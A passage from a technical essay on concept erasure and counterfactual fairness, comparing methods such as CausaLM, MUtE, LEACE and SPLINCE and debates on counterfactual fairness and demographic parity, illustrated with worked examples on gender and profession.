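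CausaLM's estimates may also be close partly by luck. The true effect compares a woman with a man, while the estimate compares a representation that includes gender with one that lacks it. Feder and colleagues acknowledge this difference as a limitation. Suppose the classifier gives joy a probability of 0.7 for a woman and 0.3 for a man, and the classifier without gender gives 0.5. The estimate is then 0.2, although switching gender changes the probability by 0.4. So if removing gender were the only change, the estimates should be about half the true effects. They are mostly higher than the true effects, which suggests that retraining changed the predictions in other ways too.

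Feder and colleagues checked for forgetting with probes, which identified gender from the retrained representations only slightly better than chance. Like independence, this does not show that a sentence and its copy have the same representation. The evidence that the retraining was useful is stronger. When they trained mood classifiers on data where gender correlated with mood and tested them on data where it did not, accuracy was 92.4% with ordinary BERT and 97.1% with the retrained version.

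### Counterfactual representations by regression

CausaLM produces a representation without the concept. Lemberger and Saillenfest instead compute what a text's representation would have been with another concept value, without rewriting the text. They proceed in three steps:

1. Split each representation x into a part x∥ that correlates with the concept and a remainder x⊥ from which no linear predictor can recover it.
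2. For each concept value z, take the texts that have this value and fit a linear regression that predicts x∥ from x⊥.
3. To give a text the value z, keep its x⊥ and replace its x∥ with the prediction W(z)x⊥ + b(z).

They justify this with a structural causal model, a set of equations that specify how each variable depends on its causes and on random noise. In the model, the concept and x⊥ both influence x∥, but the concept does not influence x⊥. The representations for each concept value follow a multidimensional bell curve, and x∥ depends linearly on x⊥. Pearl's recipe for a counterfactual is to infer the noise from the observed case, set the concept to its new value and recompute the rest. Because each concept value has its own noise, the noise for the new value remains unknown, so the recipe gives a range of possible representations. The regression gives their average.

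The assumption that x⊥ stays fixed when gender changes can fail for the 100 biographies. Here x⊥ is proportional to p − 0.6g, the value that LEACE leaves, where g and p are the gender and profession coordinates as before. If templates produced the correlation, changing a woman surgeon to a man surgeon changes this value, so gender influences x⊥. Linear guardedness makes the average x⊥ equal for women and men, but the model assumes that each individual's x⊥ stays the same.

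When the assumption fails, the method can still get individuals wrong even if it gets the average right. It moves a woman nurse from (1, 1) to (−1, −0.2) and a woman surgeon from (1, −1) to (−1, −2.2), so the women's new average equals the men's. But the woman nurse's true counterpart is at (−1, 1) if profession stays fixed and at (−1, −1) if everyone would switch. Even if only some people would switch, as in population A, the average profession coordinate of the women nurses' counterparts would be −0.5 rather than −0.2.

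Lemberger and Saillenfest tested the method on 8,000 sentences similar to those used for CausaLM. They compared each computed representation with BERT's representation of the same sentence after its gender words were changed. A gender classifier predicted the same gender for both about 94% of the time. A classifier for five moods predicted the same mood for both in 82.7% of cases, but in only 71.8% when gender and mood were correlated in its training data. The computed representations therefore usually match the real ones on gender, but often differ from them in ways that change the predicted mood.

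### MUtE and the many ways to pair people

Saillenfest showed in September 2026 that erasure and counterfactuals can be two uses of the same function. Suppose an eraser makes the representation fully independent of the concept and keeps as much other information as possible. It must then consist of one reversible function per concept value, each of which maps its group to the same shared distribution. If f₁ does this for women and f₂ for men, a woman with representation x has the counterfactual

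f₂⁻¹(f₁(x)),

which means erasing her gender and then running the men's function backwards. Both x and this counterfactual have the same erased representation. Any such eraser therefore satisfies the paired-input condition for the pairs that it defines itself.

But there are infinitely many erasers of this kind, and they define different pairs. Suppose a representation is a single number, and women's values follow a bell curve around 1 while men's follow one of the same width around −1. One eraser subtracts 1 from each woman's value and adds 1 to each man's. Another does the same and then flips the sign of each man's result. Both erasers give women and men the same bell curve around 0 and keep all the other information. But the first pairs a woman at 2 with a man at 0, while the second pairs her with a man at −2. With more dimensions, we can rotate one group's cloud of points by any angle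 before merging it with the other, and each angle gives a new set of pairs. We can't determine which set is right by testing for leakage or preserved information.

Saillenfest's method, MUtE, chooses a person's counterpart by assuming that changing a concept mostly shifts the representation by a fixed amount. It first moves each group's median to zero in every dimension and reshapes the values in each dimension into a bell curve. It then rotates the space and repeats the process so that the groups also match in other respects. The first step has the largest effect, so the counterpart lies roughly in the direction from the centre of one group to the centre of the other. MUtE uses a classifier to decide which group's function to apply, and it moves misclassified cases in roughly the wrong direction.

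Full independence also limits which pairs any such eraser can produce, because women's representations, once converted to men's, must have the same distribution as those of actual men. In the biographies, 80% of women but 20% of men are nurses, so at least three in four women nurses must have surgeons as their counterparts. This is plausible if gender influences profession, but if the correlation comes from templates or a website's selection, every true counterpart has the same profession. MUtE therefore produces pairs as if gender caused the whole correlation, whatever its actual source.

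Saillenfest also turned counterfactual representations of 628 short biographies back into text and counted how many gender words matched the new gender. The overlap between each resulting text and a reference version, in which only the gender words had changed, measures how much of the rest stayed the same.

| Method | Gender words that match | Overlap with the reference (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| Shift by the difference between group averages | 46% | 61.0 |
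| Linear optimal transport, which also matches the groups' spread | 65% | 60.5 |
| MUtE | 85% | 32.9 |
| Reference text, encoded and decoded | 98% | 78.7 |

Saillenfest argues that the first two methods have high overlap because they change too little. This is partly right, but MUtE also changed facts unrelated to gender. In one example, it turned a man with a degree from Mercyhurst College in Pennsylvania into a woman whose college was in South Carolina. The table also offers little support for the shift assumption on its own, since the plain shift changed fewer than half of the gender words.

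### Why the shift is an assumption

The case for shifts rests on evidence that language models encode many concepts as directions, but a shared direction is a weaker property than a fixed shift. If x and x′ are the representations of a counterfactual pair, a fixed shift means that x′ − x = v for every pair, while a shared direction means only that x′ − x = αv, where the distance α can differ from pair to pair. So even if we knew the shared direction, we would not know how far to move a particular person's representation.

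Lemberger and Saillenfest had rejected a fixed geometric relation between a text and its counterfactual because they saw "no justification whatsoever in any text generation mechanism" for it. They therefore gave each concept value its own noise. In *MUtE*, Saillenfest uses such a relation because it selects one eraser from infinitely many, but warns that real causal factors often interact in nonlinear ways. Applying the method without checking its geometric assumptions may have unpredictable results.

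Even the weaker property can fail in vision models. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026) tested whether 46 vision models represent a change such as "two to three" by the same direction in handwritten digits, hand gestures, and pictures of dots or spheres. Within one kind of image, a common direction was detectable in every case, but it carried over to another kind in only 46.9% of comparisons. The figure was 81.7% for "ancient to modern" and 18.3% for "dry to wet".

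These results don't show that a shift is wrong for gender in biographies. Models with more consistent directions within one kind of image also tended to have directions that carried over better to other kinds. But Sonthalia and colleagues had no true counterfactual pairs either. They matched images with one concept value to images with the other by minimizing the total distance between paired images, which assumes that an image's counterpart lies nearby.

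## The path-based view: some correlates may stay

On the path-based view, an eraser should remove some effects of a concept and keep others. Anyone who builds counterfactual pairs has to decide whether changing a person's gender also changes their profession. The path-based view requires making this kind of decision explicitly for each causal path. *SPARC* (2024), a paper on fair prediction, gives the example of diseases that occur mostly in one sex. A diagnostic model should be able to use that fact, but a patient's sex should not affect its output in other ways.

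### Resolving variables and proxies

The main definitions come from research on fair decisions. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) starts with a causal graph and lets the user label some of its variables.

A resolving variable is one that gender (or another protected attribute) influences in a way "that we accept as non-discriminatory". One example is the choice of department in the Berkeley admissions data. The university admitted women less often than men overall because women applied to more competitive departments. After adjusting for department, it admitted women slightly more often. A decision exhibits unresolved discrimination if a chain of arrows leads from gender to the decision without passing through a resolving variable.

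A proxy, in their narrower sense, is a variable, such as a first name, that gender influences and that the user thinks should not affect the decision. A decision exhibits potential proxy discrimination if a chain of arrows leads from gender through a proxy to the decision.

The two labels treat unexamined paths in opposite ways. Labeling resolving variables forbids every path that nobody has justified, which Kilbertus and colleagues call the skeptic viewpoint. Labeling proxies allows every path that nobody has flagged, which is the benevolent viewpoint. If gender influences hobbies and nobody has thought about hobbies, the skeptic removes their influence, while the benevolent auditor keeps it.

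Proxies also make experiments easier to imagine. Nobody can assign a gender to an applicant, but anyone can change the name on a CV. The definition of proxy discrimination therefore intervenes on the proxy P and not on gender. A decision R is free of it if

P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′)) for all p and p′.

### Cancelling the influence of a name

Suppose a firm ranks applicants partly by the rating that an earlier recruiter gave them, and this recruiter saw their names. Let A be +1 for women and −1 for men, P how feminine the name sounds, and X the rating. The numbers here are invented, but the graph is the one that Kilbertus and colleagues use:

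P = 0.8A + N_P

X = 0.5A − 0.5P + N_X

R = λ_P P + λ_X X

N_P and N_X are independent noise terms with an average of zero. The firm chooses the weights λ_P and λ_X. The women in this example are better qualified on average, which adds 0.5A to the rating, but the recruiter subtracts half a point for each unit of femininity in the name.

To find the influence of the name, set P to a fixed value p and substitute:

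R = (λ_P − 0.5λ_X) p + λ_X (0.5A + N_X).

Only the first term depends on p, so the name has no influence exactly when λ_P = 0.5λ_X. If β is the effect of the proxy on the rating (here −0.5), the general condition is λ_P = −λ_X β. With λ_X = 1, the firm should use X + 0.5P, which adds back what the recruiter subtracted.

The firm therefore has to look at the name to be fair about it. If it deletes names from its data, λ_P is zero and the recruiter's penalty stays in the rating. Ignoring a proxy is enough when the proxy does not influence any other feature.

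The corrected score equals 0.5A + N_X, so it still contains information about gender. This is leakage on the statistical view, but it is acceptable on the benevolent viewpoint because the remaining difference between women and men does not come from their names.

In practice the firm would have to estimate β, and simply regressing ratings on names gives the wrong value. If N_P has a variance of 0.36, so that P has a variance of 1, the slope is −0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = −0.1, because the applicants with feminine names are mostly women, who are better qualified. Subtracting −0.1P from X gives X + 0.1P, which is uncorrelated with the name. But changing the name by one unit still changes the adjusted rating by −0.4.

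Kilbertus and colleagues warn against treating such adjusted features as a "fair representation". Their warning applies directly to LEACE, which would return (0, X + 0.1P) if we used it to erase the name from the pair (P, X). No linear probe could then recover the name, but four-fifths of the recruiter's penalty would remain.

### Why the correction may need gender itself

We now replace the name with a resolving variable E, such as years of training, and keep the same arrows. The firm wants to remove gender's direct effect on the rating, 0.5A, but keep its effect through training. In the name example, a term in P could cancel the name's influence because every forbidden path passed through P. Here the forbidden paths are those that avoid E, and gender is the only variable they have in common.

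If the firm sees only E and X, the obvious way to remove the direct effect is to set λ_X to zero, ignoring the rating. This also discards the rating's information about training. If the firm also sees gender, it can subtract 0.5A from the rating and keep everything else. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) concludes more generally that a predictor without access to the protected attribute cannot remove the unresolved influence without also removing some resolved influence.

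The order of an eraser's steps therefore matters. Suppose a representation has one coordinate each for gender, training and the rating. An eraser can use the gender coordinate to correct the rating and then delete the gender coordinate. If it deletes the gender coordinate first, the other two coordinates don't determine how much to correct a given person's rating.

### Path-specific counterfactual fairness

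*Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) applies the same idea to individuals. A decision about a woman is fair if it would have been the same had she been a man along the unfair pathways only. Chiappa and Gillam estimate the part of each variable that is particular to her, then recompute the variables with "man" along the unfair pathways and "woman" along the others. They object that the cancellation above discards everything in the proxy, including information that has nothing to do with gender. This doesn't matter when the proxy is a name, but it could when the proxy is a variable such as marital status.

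Chiappa and Gillam tested their method on 4,526 Berkeley applicants, after altering the data so that admissions discriminated against women. A model that used both gender and department predicted 71.6% of the decisions, and one that used only department predicted 67.9%. Their method predicted 67.1%, so it lost little of the permitted information. On census data about income, an earlier method had reduced accuracy from 82% to 72% by limiting the unfair effect. Chiappa and Gillam's method stayed near 80% for much of the training, but further training reduced its accuracy to that of a dummy classifier.

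### Independence among people with the same profession

Representations rarely come with a causal graph, so researchers look for a condition that they can test on data. If gender may influence a representation R only through a permitted variable V, then R should reveal nothing about gender among people with the same V:

I(R; C | V) = 0.

He and colleagues' conditional leakage on chest X-rays measures departures from this condition, with the diagnosis as V.

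The condition also limits the total leakage. By the chain rule for mutual information,

I(R; C) ≤ I(V; C) + I(R; C | V) = I(V; C),

so the 100 biographies can leak at most 0.28 bits about gender if profession is the permitted variable. As the data-processing inequality showed, they must leak at least 0.28 bits if profession remains fully recoverable. An eraser that satisfies both requirements therefore leaks exactly 0.28 bits. Deleting the gender coordinate does this.

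Permitting profession also changes which test is right when gender influences profession. The within-profession test is then the right one, as it already was for the templates and the website. (The control concept in CausaLM also protects a correlate, but that correlate must not be an effect of the concept, while a resolving variable is one.)

### When profession is a common effect

Conditional independence can give the wrong answer if something besides gender influences the permitted variable. Suppose there are 100 women and 100 men, half of each from families of doctors, and everyone becomes either a surgeon or a nurse:

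| | Family of doctors | Other family |
|---|---|---|
| Men who become surgeons | 50 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| Women who become surgeons | 25 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

Gender does not influence family background, but all 25 women surgeons come from families of doctors, compared with 50 of the 75 men surgeons. Among nurses, 25 of the 75 women and none of the 25 men come from such families. A coordinate that records only family background therefore predicts gender within each profession, so an eraser that enforces conditional independence has to damage that coordinate.

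The same effect can hide real discrimination. Suppose a score gives one point for coming from a family of doctors and subtracts a third of a point from every woman. Women and men have the same average score among surgeons (2/3) and among nurses (0), so a linear probe for gender trained within each profession with a convex loss does no better than a constant guess. Over the whole population, however, women average 1/6 and men 1/2.

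Holding family background fixed as well reveals the penalty. Among surgeons from families of doctors, men score 1 and women 2/3. Chiappa and Gillam make this adjustment for any common cause of the permitted variable and the decision. If nobody has measured the common cause, simple methods such as regression cannot estimate the effect.

Kilbertus and colleagues prove that even when every variable in the graph is measured, no criterion based only on observed data can always determine whether an optimal predictor exhibits unresolved discrimination. Their proof takes two scenarios from earlier work by Hardt, Price and Srebro and reinterprets them as causal graphs that produce identical data. In the first graph, gender influences a permitted feature X₁, which influences the outcome. In the second, gender influences the outcome, the outcome influences X₂, and X₁ is the sum of gender and X₂. The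 optimal predictor equals X₁ in both graphs, but in the second it combines gender with X₂ directly, so its use of gender does not pass through a permitted feature.

This construction works only if certain numbers match exactly. Kilbertus and colleagues argue that such matches arise naturally when people design predictors, even though they might seem too unlikely to worry about. For instance, the firm that adds back the recruiter's penalty chooses its weights so that two influences cancel.

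### SPLINCE: protecting a label under linear guardedness

SPLINCE, which Holstege and colleagues first called SPLICE, lets a user choose a label to protect. Write x for the representation, shifted so that its average is zero, z for the concept and y for the label. Σ_xz lists the covariance of each coordinate with the concept, and Σ_xy does the same for the label. SPLINCE chooses the matrix P that minimizes

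E‖Px − x‖² subject to PΣ_xz = 0 and PΣ_xy = Σ_xy.

The condition PΣ_xz = 0 is LEACE's and guarantees linear guardedness. The condition PΣ_xy = Σ_xy keeps every coordinate's covariance with the label exactly as it was. The solution is

P = W⁺V(UᵀV)⁻¹UᵀW.

Here W rescales the data so that all directions have equal variance, and W⁺ undoes this. After rescaling, the columns of U span everything perpendicular to the concept's direction. The columns of V span the label's direction and everything perpendicular to both directions. Both methods remove the concept by moving each point along the concept's direction. LEACE moves each point as little as possible, while SPLINCE moves it so that the label's direction stays intact, which is impossible if the two directions coincide.

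For the 100 biographies, with profession as the label, the profession coordinate changes as follows:

| | Original | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 women nurses | 1 | 0.4 | 0.625 |
| 10 women surgeons | −1 | −1.6 | −2.5 |
| 10 men nurses | 1 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 40 men surgeons | −1 | −0.4 | −0.625 |

The average nurse is at 1 originally, at 0.64 after LEACE and at 1 after SPLINCE. But women and men in the same profession, who were at the same value originally, are 1.2 apart after LEACE and 1.875 apart after SPLINCE. So although SPLINCE protects a permitted label, its result in this example is further than LEACE's from what the path-based view requires. This follows from keeping linear guardedness over the whole population. He and colleagues proved that this is incompatible with linear guardedness within each group when the label correlates with the concept.

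The table also shows why retraining can make the two methods equivalent. Each SPLINCE value is the LEACE value divided by 0.64, so a new classifier can undo the difference by rescaling its weight. SPLINCE also makes the gender coordinate nonzero, but only with a multiple of the same number. Holstege and colleagues similarly prove the general result by using a reversible linear map between the outputs of any two projections that delete the same directions. Their proof assumes that the classifier depends on the representation only through a weighted sum, and that its loss has a unique minimum and no penalty on large weights.

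A penalty on large weights breaks the equivalence. SPLINCE's vectors in this example are 1.82 times as long as LEACE's, so a classifier can produce the same scores with smaller weights, which reduces the usual squared penalty to less than a third. Holstege and colleagues' fairness experiments rely on this exception. They trained BERT to recognize professors in *Bias in Bios*, using training sets in which being a professor was correlated with being a man to varying degrees. They then erased gender, retrained the last layer with a penalty, and tested it on data without the correlation. One measure was worst-group accuracy, the accuracy for the combination of gender and profession on which the classifier did worst. They report that SPLINCE improved fairness when the training data were highly imbalanced. In a further comparison on the biographies, however, it had no advantage over LEACE.

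The other exception is a frozen last layer, which is normal for language models because they are expensive to retrain. The Llama experiments described earlier are examples of this case. Under the path-based view, it is acceptable for a model to predict "she" because of what a word such as "waitress" means, but not because most people in a job are women. SPLINCE came closer to this goal than LEACE did in Llama 3 8B, but in Llama 2 7B it made the effect of factual gender stronger than before the edit.

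The biographies suggest a possible reason for the overshoot. If a frozen classifier's score is the profession coordinate p, then after SPLINCE its score is about 1.56p − 0.94g, where g is gender. The weight on profession has to rise from 1 to 1.56 because the new gender term would otherwise reduce the score's covariance with profession. SPLINCE can therefore preserve this covariance exactly while greatly changing how much the label itself affects the score.

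Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, try to separate the concept from the task before erasing anything. They measure interference, the share of a probe's ability to predict the task that disappears when LEACE removes the concept. They then train a transformation of the representation to reduce interference. Applying this transformation before existing erasers raised worst-group accuracy by 21.89 points on average, with similar leakage.

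This suggests that we can avoid much, but not all, of the damage from ordinary erasure. If we measure a probe by the share of variance it explains, the interference between gender and profession in the 100 biographies is 0.36, the square of their correlation. No transformation that keeps profession perfectly predictable can reduce the interference below 0.36, because the labels themselves are correlated.

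### Who decides that a path is acceptable?

Somebody has to decide which paths are acceptable, because a causal graph cannot show this, and a wrong decision can excuse discrimination. Suppose a bank lends only to surgeons, and an auditor has labelled profession as a resolving variable. In the constructed biographies, 80% of the men and 20% of the women would get a loan, and the bank would pass the audit. If hospitals had turned women away from surgical training, the bank would be passing that discrimination on with the auditor's approval.

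Even the standard example is open to dispute. Chiappa and Gillam state that the effect of gender through choice of department "is not unfair". Someone who thinks schools steer girls away from certain subjects, or that a university gives fewer places to departments that attract women, could reasonably disagree, and the admissions data would look the same either way.

Defenders of the path-based view can answer that every other definition makes the same judgement implicitly. Requiring an eraser to remove all information about gender amounts to permitting no path. Chiappa and Gillam argue that requiring representations to contain no information on the sensitive attribute presupposes that its influence is entirely unfair. Kilbertus and colleagues show that the familiar statistical criteria have causal counterparts that differ only in the list of resolving variables. An empty list gives a criterion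 resembling the requirement that decisions be independent of gender, while a list containing only the true outcome gives one resembling equalized odds, which requires independence among people with the same outcome.

The counterfactual definitions fit the same pattern. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) shows that path-specific fairness becomes counterfactual fairness if it covers all paths from the attribute to the decision. Swapping only the gender words in a biography implicitly permits every path through profession and hobbies. Kumar and colleagues permit any correlate that the concept does not cause, even one that an employer could use to reject women.

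This answer is right that no definition avoids the judgement, but making the judgement openly does not automatically make it better. The organisation whose model is under audit often draws up the list of resolving variables, and each entry makes the audit easier to pass. Full independence is a crude rule, but nobody can weaken it by adding entries. The skeptic's default offers some protection because it requires whoever wants to keep a path to justify it, much as discrimination law can require an employer to justify a criterion that excludes more women than men.

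Labelling whole variables is also too coarse for some cases. Years of experience may reflect both skill and an employer's earlier refusal to hire women, so neither "resolving" nor "proxy" fits. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) proposes inferring hidden fair variables from observed variables known to be fair, and basing predictions on the inferred variables. Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that a full treatment would judge every path separately, but they consider this tedious in practice and think their two labels cover most relevant cases.

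## When the statistical and counterfactual tests give different verdicts

Deleting the gender coordinate from the 100 constructed biographies leaves one number per person, +1 for a nurse and −1 for a surgeon. Whether this edit removed gender depends on the definition, and in one case also on why gender and profession are correlated:

| Test | Gender influences profession | A template influences both | A website selects on both |
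|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing predicts gender | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Swapping names and pronouns changes nothing | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| The same person, had they been of the other gender, would have the same representation | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Gender has no influence except through profession | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The representation fails the first test because profession still provides 0.28 bits of information about gender, regardless of what produced the correlation. It passes the second because names and pronouns affect only the deleted coordinate, and it passes the last because only profession remains.

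The third test concerns the person as well as the text. It can fail only if gender influences profession, so that a woman who is a nurse might have been a surgeon had she been a man.

### Between 60 and 100 people

The counts do not show how many people would have had another profession. Suppose that gender influences profession and that the two have no common cause. The women in the data then show what everyone would do as a woman, so 80% of people would be nurses as women, and by the same reasoning 20% would be nurses as men. If a is the share of people who would be nurses either way, the other shares follow:

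| Profession as a woman | Profession as a man | Share of people |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Nurse | a |
| Nurse | Surgeon | 0.8 − a |
| Surgeon | Nurse | 0.2 − a |
| Surgeon | Surgeon | a |

The representation changes for people in the two middle rows, whose combined share is 1 − 2a. No share can be negative, so a lies between 0 and 0.2. The edit therefore fails for 60% to 100% of people. Populations A and B from the introduction are the two extremes.

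*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) derives such limits for any two yes-or-no variables and shows that they are sharp, meaning that nobody can narrow them without further assumptions. One such assumption is monotonicity, which here means that nobody would be a surgeon as a woman but a nurse as a man. The third row is then zero, a is 0.2, and the answer is exactly 60%. Monotonicity is plausible if schools only steer women towards nursing, but a single woman who became a surgeon only to defy a sexist teacher would violate it. Even under monotonicity, we would know that 30 of the 40 women nurses would have been surgeons as men, but not which 30.

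### A fair coin that hides gender

The opposite disagreement, in which the statistical test passes and the counterfactual tests fail, needs no correlation at all. Let A be 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, let U be a fair coin toss unrelated to gender, and let the edited representation be R = A XOR U, which is 1 if A and U differ and 0 if they are equal:

| | U = 0 | U = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Man | 0 | 1 |
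| Woman | 1 | 0 |

Half the women and half the men have R = 1, so R carries no information about gender. But if we change any person's gender and leave the coin alone, R flips. This is the extreme case of the gap Fawkes and Evans found between independence and invariance.

The coin U could be a property of the text, such as whether a biography has an odd number of words. Swapping "she" for "he" does not change the word count, so the swap flips R in every biography. Using the definition that permits gender to influence R through profession does not help, because this influence does not pass through profession. The usual check for that definition does not detect the problem, since R is also independent of gender among people with the same profession.

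If an employer hires everyone with R = 1, women and men get jobs at the same rate, but every rejected applicant would have been hired as the other gender. The rule is acceptable to someone who cares about equal treatment of groups, but close to the worst possible for someone who cares about individuals. As with the perfect erasure function, anyone who knows both R and U can work out the person's gender.

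A trained eraser is unlikely to find a perfectly fair coin, but it can pass a test on real data with a slightly biased one. If U were 1 in 51% of biographies, the best possible probe would identify gender with 51% accuracy. An auditor would need roughly 10,000 biographies to distinguish that from guessing.

### Kusner and colleagues' definition

Researchers on fair prediction have argued about the same two cases. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a predictor Ŷ counterfactually fair if, for every person with features x and protected attribute a,

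P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y and every other value a′. U now stands for all background variables, the facts about a person that none of the observed variables cause. Computing the right-hand side follows Pearl's recipe for counterfactuals, so it requires structural equations that link each observed variable to its causes and to U.

One of their examples is a car insurer. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. People of a certain race also prefer red cars, but they do not drive more aggressively. With X for the preference for red and Y for the accident rate, the equations are

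X = αA + βU and Y = γU.

An insurer that looks only at the car charges people of that race more. If it also knows the driver's race, it can compute U = (X − αA)/β and charge according to γU, which would be the same if the driver had been of another race.

The fair price also satisfies demographic parity, which requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group. This is the independence that the statistical view requires, applied to a prediction instead of a representation. If R is independent of a concept, every predictor that uses only R satisfies demographic parity for that concept.

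Kusner and colleagues prove that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity if three conditions hold. The background variables must be independent of the protected attribute. The person's observed features and protected attribute must determine every background variable the predictor uses. Any observed variable the predictor uses must be independent of the attribute given those background variables.

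To see why the first condition matters, suppose that ability follows the same bell curve among women and men, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A law school sees one exam score per applicant, equal to ability plus noise. If the noise has a variance of 1 for men and 3 for women, the school's best estimates of ability have a variance of 1/2 for men and 1/4 for women. If the school admits everyone whose estimate exceeds 1, it admits 7.9% of the men and 2.3% of the women. The estimates therefore violate demographic parity even though ability satisfies it.

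### Basically equivalent?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity imply each other. Their proof that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity assumes that the background variables are independent of the protected attribute. Under this assumption, a prediction that depends only on the background variables and does not change when the attribute changes must have the same distribution in every group. They find the assumption in every causal model they know of, and they also defend it on moral grounds, since otherwise a person's inherent "worthiness" would depend on race or gender.

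For the other direction, they take any predictor that satisfies demographic parity and define a new model in which its output is the background variable. A second predictor repeats this variable. Because the first predictor satisfies demographic parity, the variable is independent of the protected attribute. The second predictor also ignores the attribute, so it is counterfactually fair in the new model.

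Applying this argument to the coin example means treating R as a background fact about each person that gender does not influence. But R was computed from gender, so the new model is false, and in the true model R flips whenever gender does. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that demographic parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness when someone has already specified the causal model. Their theorem applies when they "can build a causal model" of their choice.

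Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, argues that neither counterfactual fairness nor demographic parity implies the other in general. Silva was one of the four people who proposed counterfactual fairness. A counterfactually fair predictor may use a variable that the protected attribute does not influence but that correlates with it for another reason, and its predictions then differ between groups. Profession is such a variable in the template-made biographies. Rosenblatt and Witter's premise excludes this case because it does not allow the protected attribute and the variable to have a common cause.

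Silva's counterexample to the other direction converts a score X into a standard score within the person's own group,

Ŷ = (X − μ_A) / σ_A,

where μ_A and σ_A are the group's average and standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve in each group, the standard scores have the same distribution in both, so demographic parity holds. Now take a woman one standard deviation above the average for women. Her standard score as a man depends on ρ, the correlation between the scores that the same person would get as a woman and as a man. It follows a bell curve with an average of ρ and a variance of 1 − ρ². If ρ is 1, she would be exactly one standard deviation above the average for men, and the predictor is counterfactually fair. If ρ is 0.5, she would be above the men's average with a probability of only 72%, and if ρ is 0, with a probability of 50%.

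Nobody can estimate ρ from data, because nobody has both scores for the same person. Even randomly assigning gender would reveal only the separate distribution of each score. Silva shows that it is easy to assume a value of ρ without noticing. For example, the equation X = A + ε, with one noise term ε for each person, implies that ρ is 1. If each person instead has a different noise term for each value of A, the data and the results of every experiment can be the same, but X − A is no longer counterfactually fair. In Silva's summary, Rosenblatt and Witter's critics can accept "Strong Causal Assumptions ⇒ (Demographic Parity ⇒ Counterfactual Fairness)".

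Silva is right that neither counterfactual fairness nor demographic parity implies the other without further assumptions. Inferring demographic parity from counterfactual fairness requires assuming that nothing the predictor relies on correlates with the attribute through a common cause or selection. The reverse inference requires assuming a specific link between a person's actual and counterfactual outcomes. Rosenblatt and Witter's construction is still a useful warning, because if a company may choose the causal model after building its predictor, a certificate of counterfactual fairness guarantees nothing beyond demographic parity.

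The first direction, that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity, lets an auditor refute a claim of counterfactual fairness by showing with ordinary data that demographic parity fails. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves this implication for models of the Berkeley admissions without common causes. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) cites Rosenblatt and Witter for a full equivalence, which is more than this result supports, and treats the known weaknesses of demographic parity as weaknesses of counterfactual fairness.

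### Ability or luck?

*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026) gives a different equivalence. It considers a student whose ability V does not depend on gender. Ability, gender and luck together determine the student's coursework, and V can be recovered from the coursework and gender. The student's counterfactual version has the other gender and the same V, but newly drawn luck. Under these assumptions, a predictor is counterfactually fair exactly when its predictions have the same distribution for women and men of equal ability. Because ability is independent of gender, counterfactual fairness implies ordinary demographic parity, but the reverse does not hold.

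They show the gap using artificial data in which greater ability raises a feature in one group and lowers it in the other. An existing method that enforces ordinary demographic parity matches high values in one group with high values in the other, so it treats the most able people in one group like the least able in the other. It removed the entire difference between the groups' overall distributions but left a quarter of the original counterfactual unfairness. Their method removed both, but its prediction error was about 18% higher.

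Drawing new luck avoids Silva's problem, because the unknown correlation ρ no longer matters. But it requires deciding what counts as luck, and the data are identical either way. In the coin example, R passes if U is luck, because a fresh toss gives R the same distribution for both genders, but R fails for everyone if U is a lasting trait of the person.

The method used to estimate ability (V) also affects the result. Generali Lince and colleagues ran the demographic parity method on records of American law students, using two different estimates of V. Counterfactual unfairness fell to 9% of its original level with one estimate and rose to 16.6 times that level with the other.

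### Three sources of bias, three group measures

Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, ask which test on ordinary data matches counterfactual fairness for a given source of bias. They describe three cases:

- **Measurement error.** Race affects whether the police report a crime but not whether someone commits it. Counterfactual fairness then matches demographic parity.
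- **Selection on the label.** The data come from people who had lab tests, and both having the disease and having a high income make a test more likely. The matching measure is equalized odds, or independence among people with the same outcome.
- **Selection on the predictors.** A bank has data only on its own customers, and both their finances and their group affect who becomes one. The match is calibration, which requires the outcome to be independent of the group among people with the same prediction.

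They tested this on census data about income, adding an artificial protected attribute and each kind of bias in turn. For every biased dataset they built a counterfactually fair predictor and measured how far it was from satisfying each group measure:

| Source of bias | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | −0.0005 | 0.0906 | −0.8158 |
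| Selection on the label | 0.1321 | −0.0021 | 0.2225 |
| Selection on the predictors | 0.1428 | 0.0789 | 0.0040 |

The gap is close to zero for the matching measure and much larger for the other two, as the theory predicts.

The experiment supports only the inference from counterfactual fairness to the group measure. The reverse inference requires faithfulness, the assumption that effects never cancel exactly, so that any independence in the data reflects a missing connection in the graph. The coin example violates faithfulness because gender affects R, yet the two are independent.

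Anthis and Veitch also assume that nothing else in the graph causes the protected attribute, and that the association between the attribute and the label is "purely spurious". The second assumption means that once the attribute is known, only the part of the input that the attribute does not influence carries information about the label.

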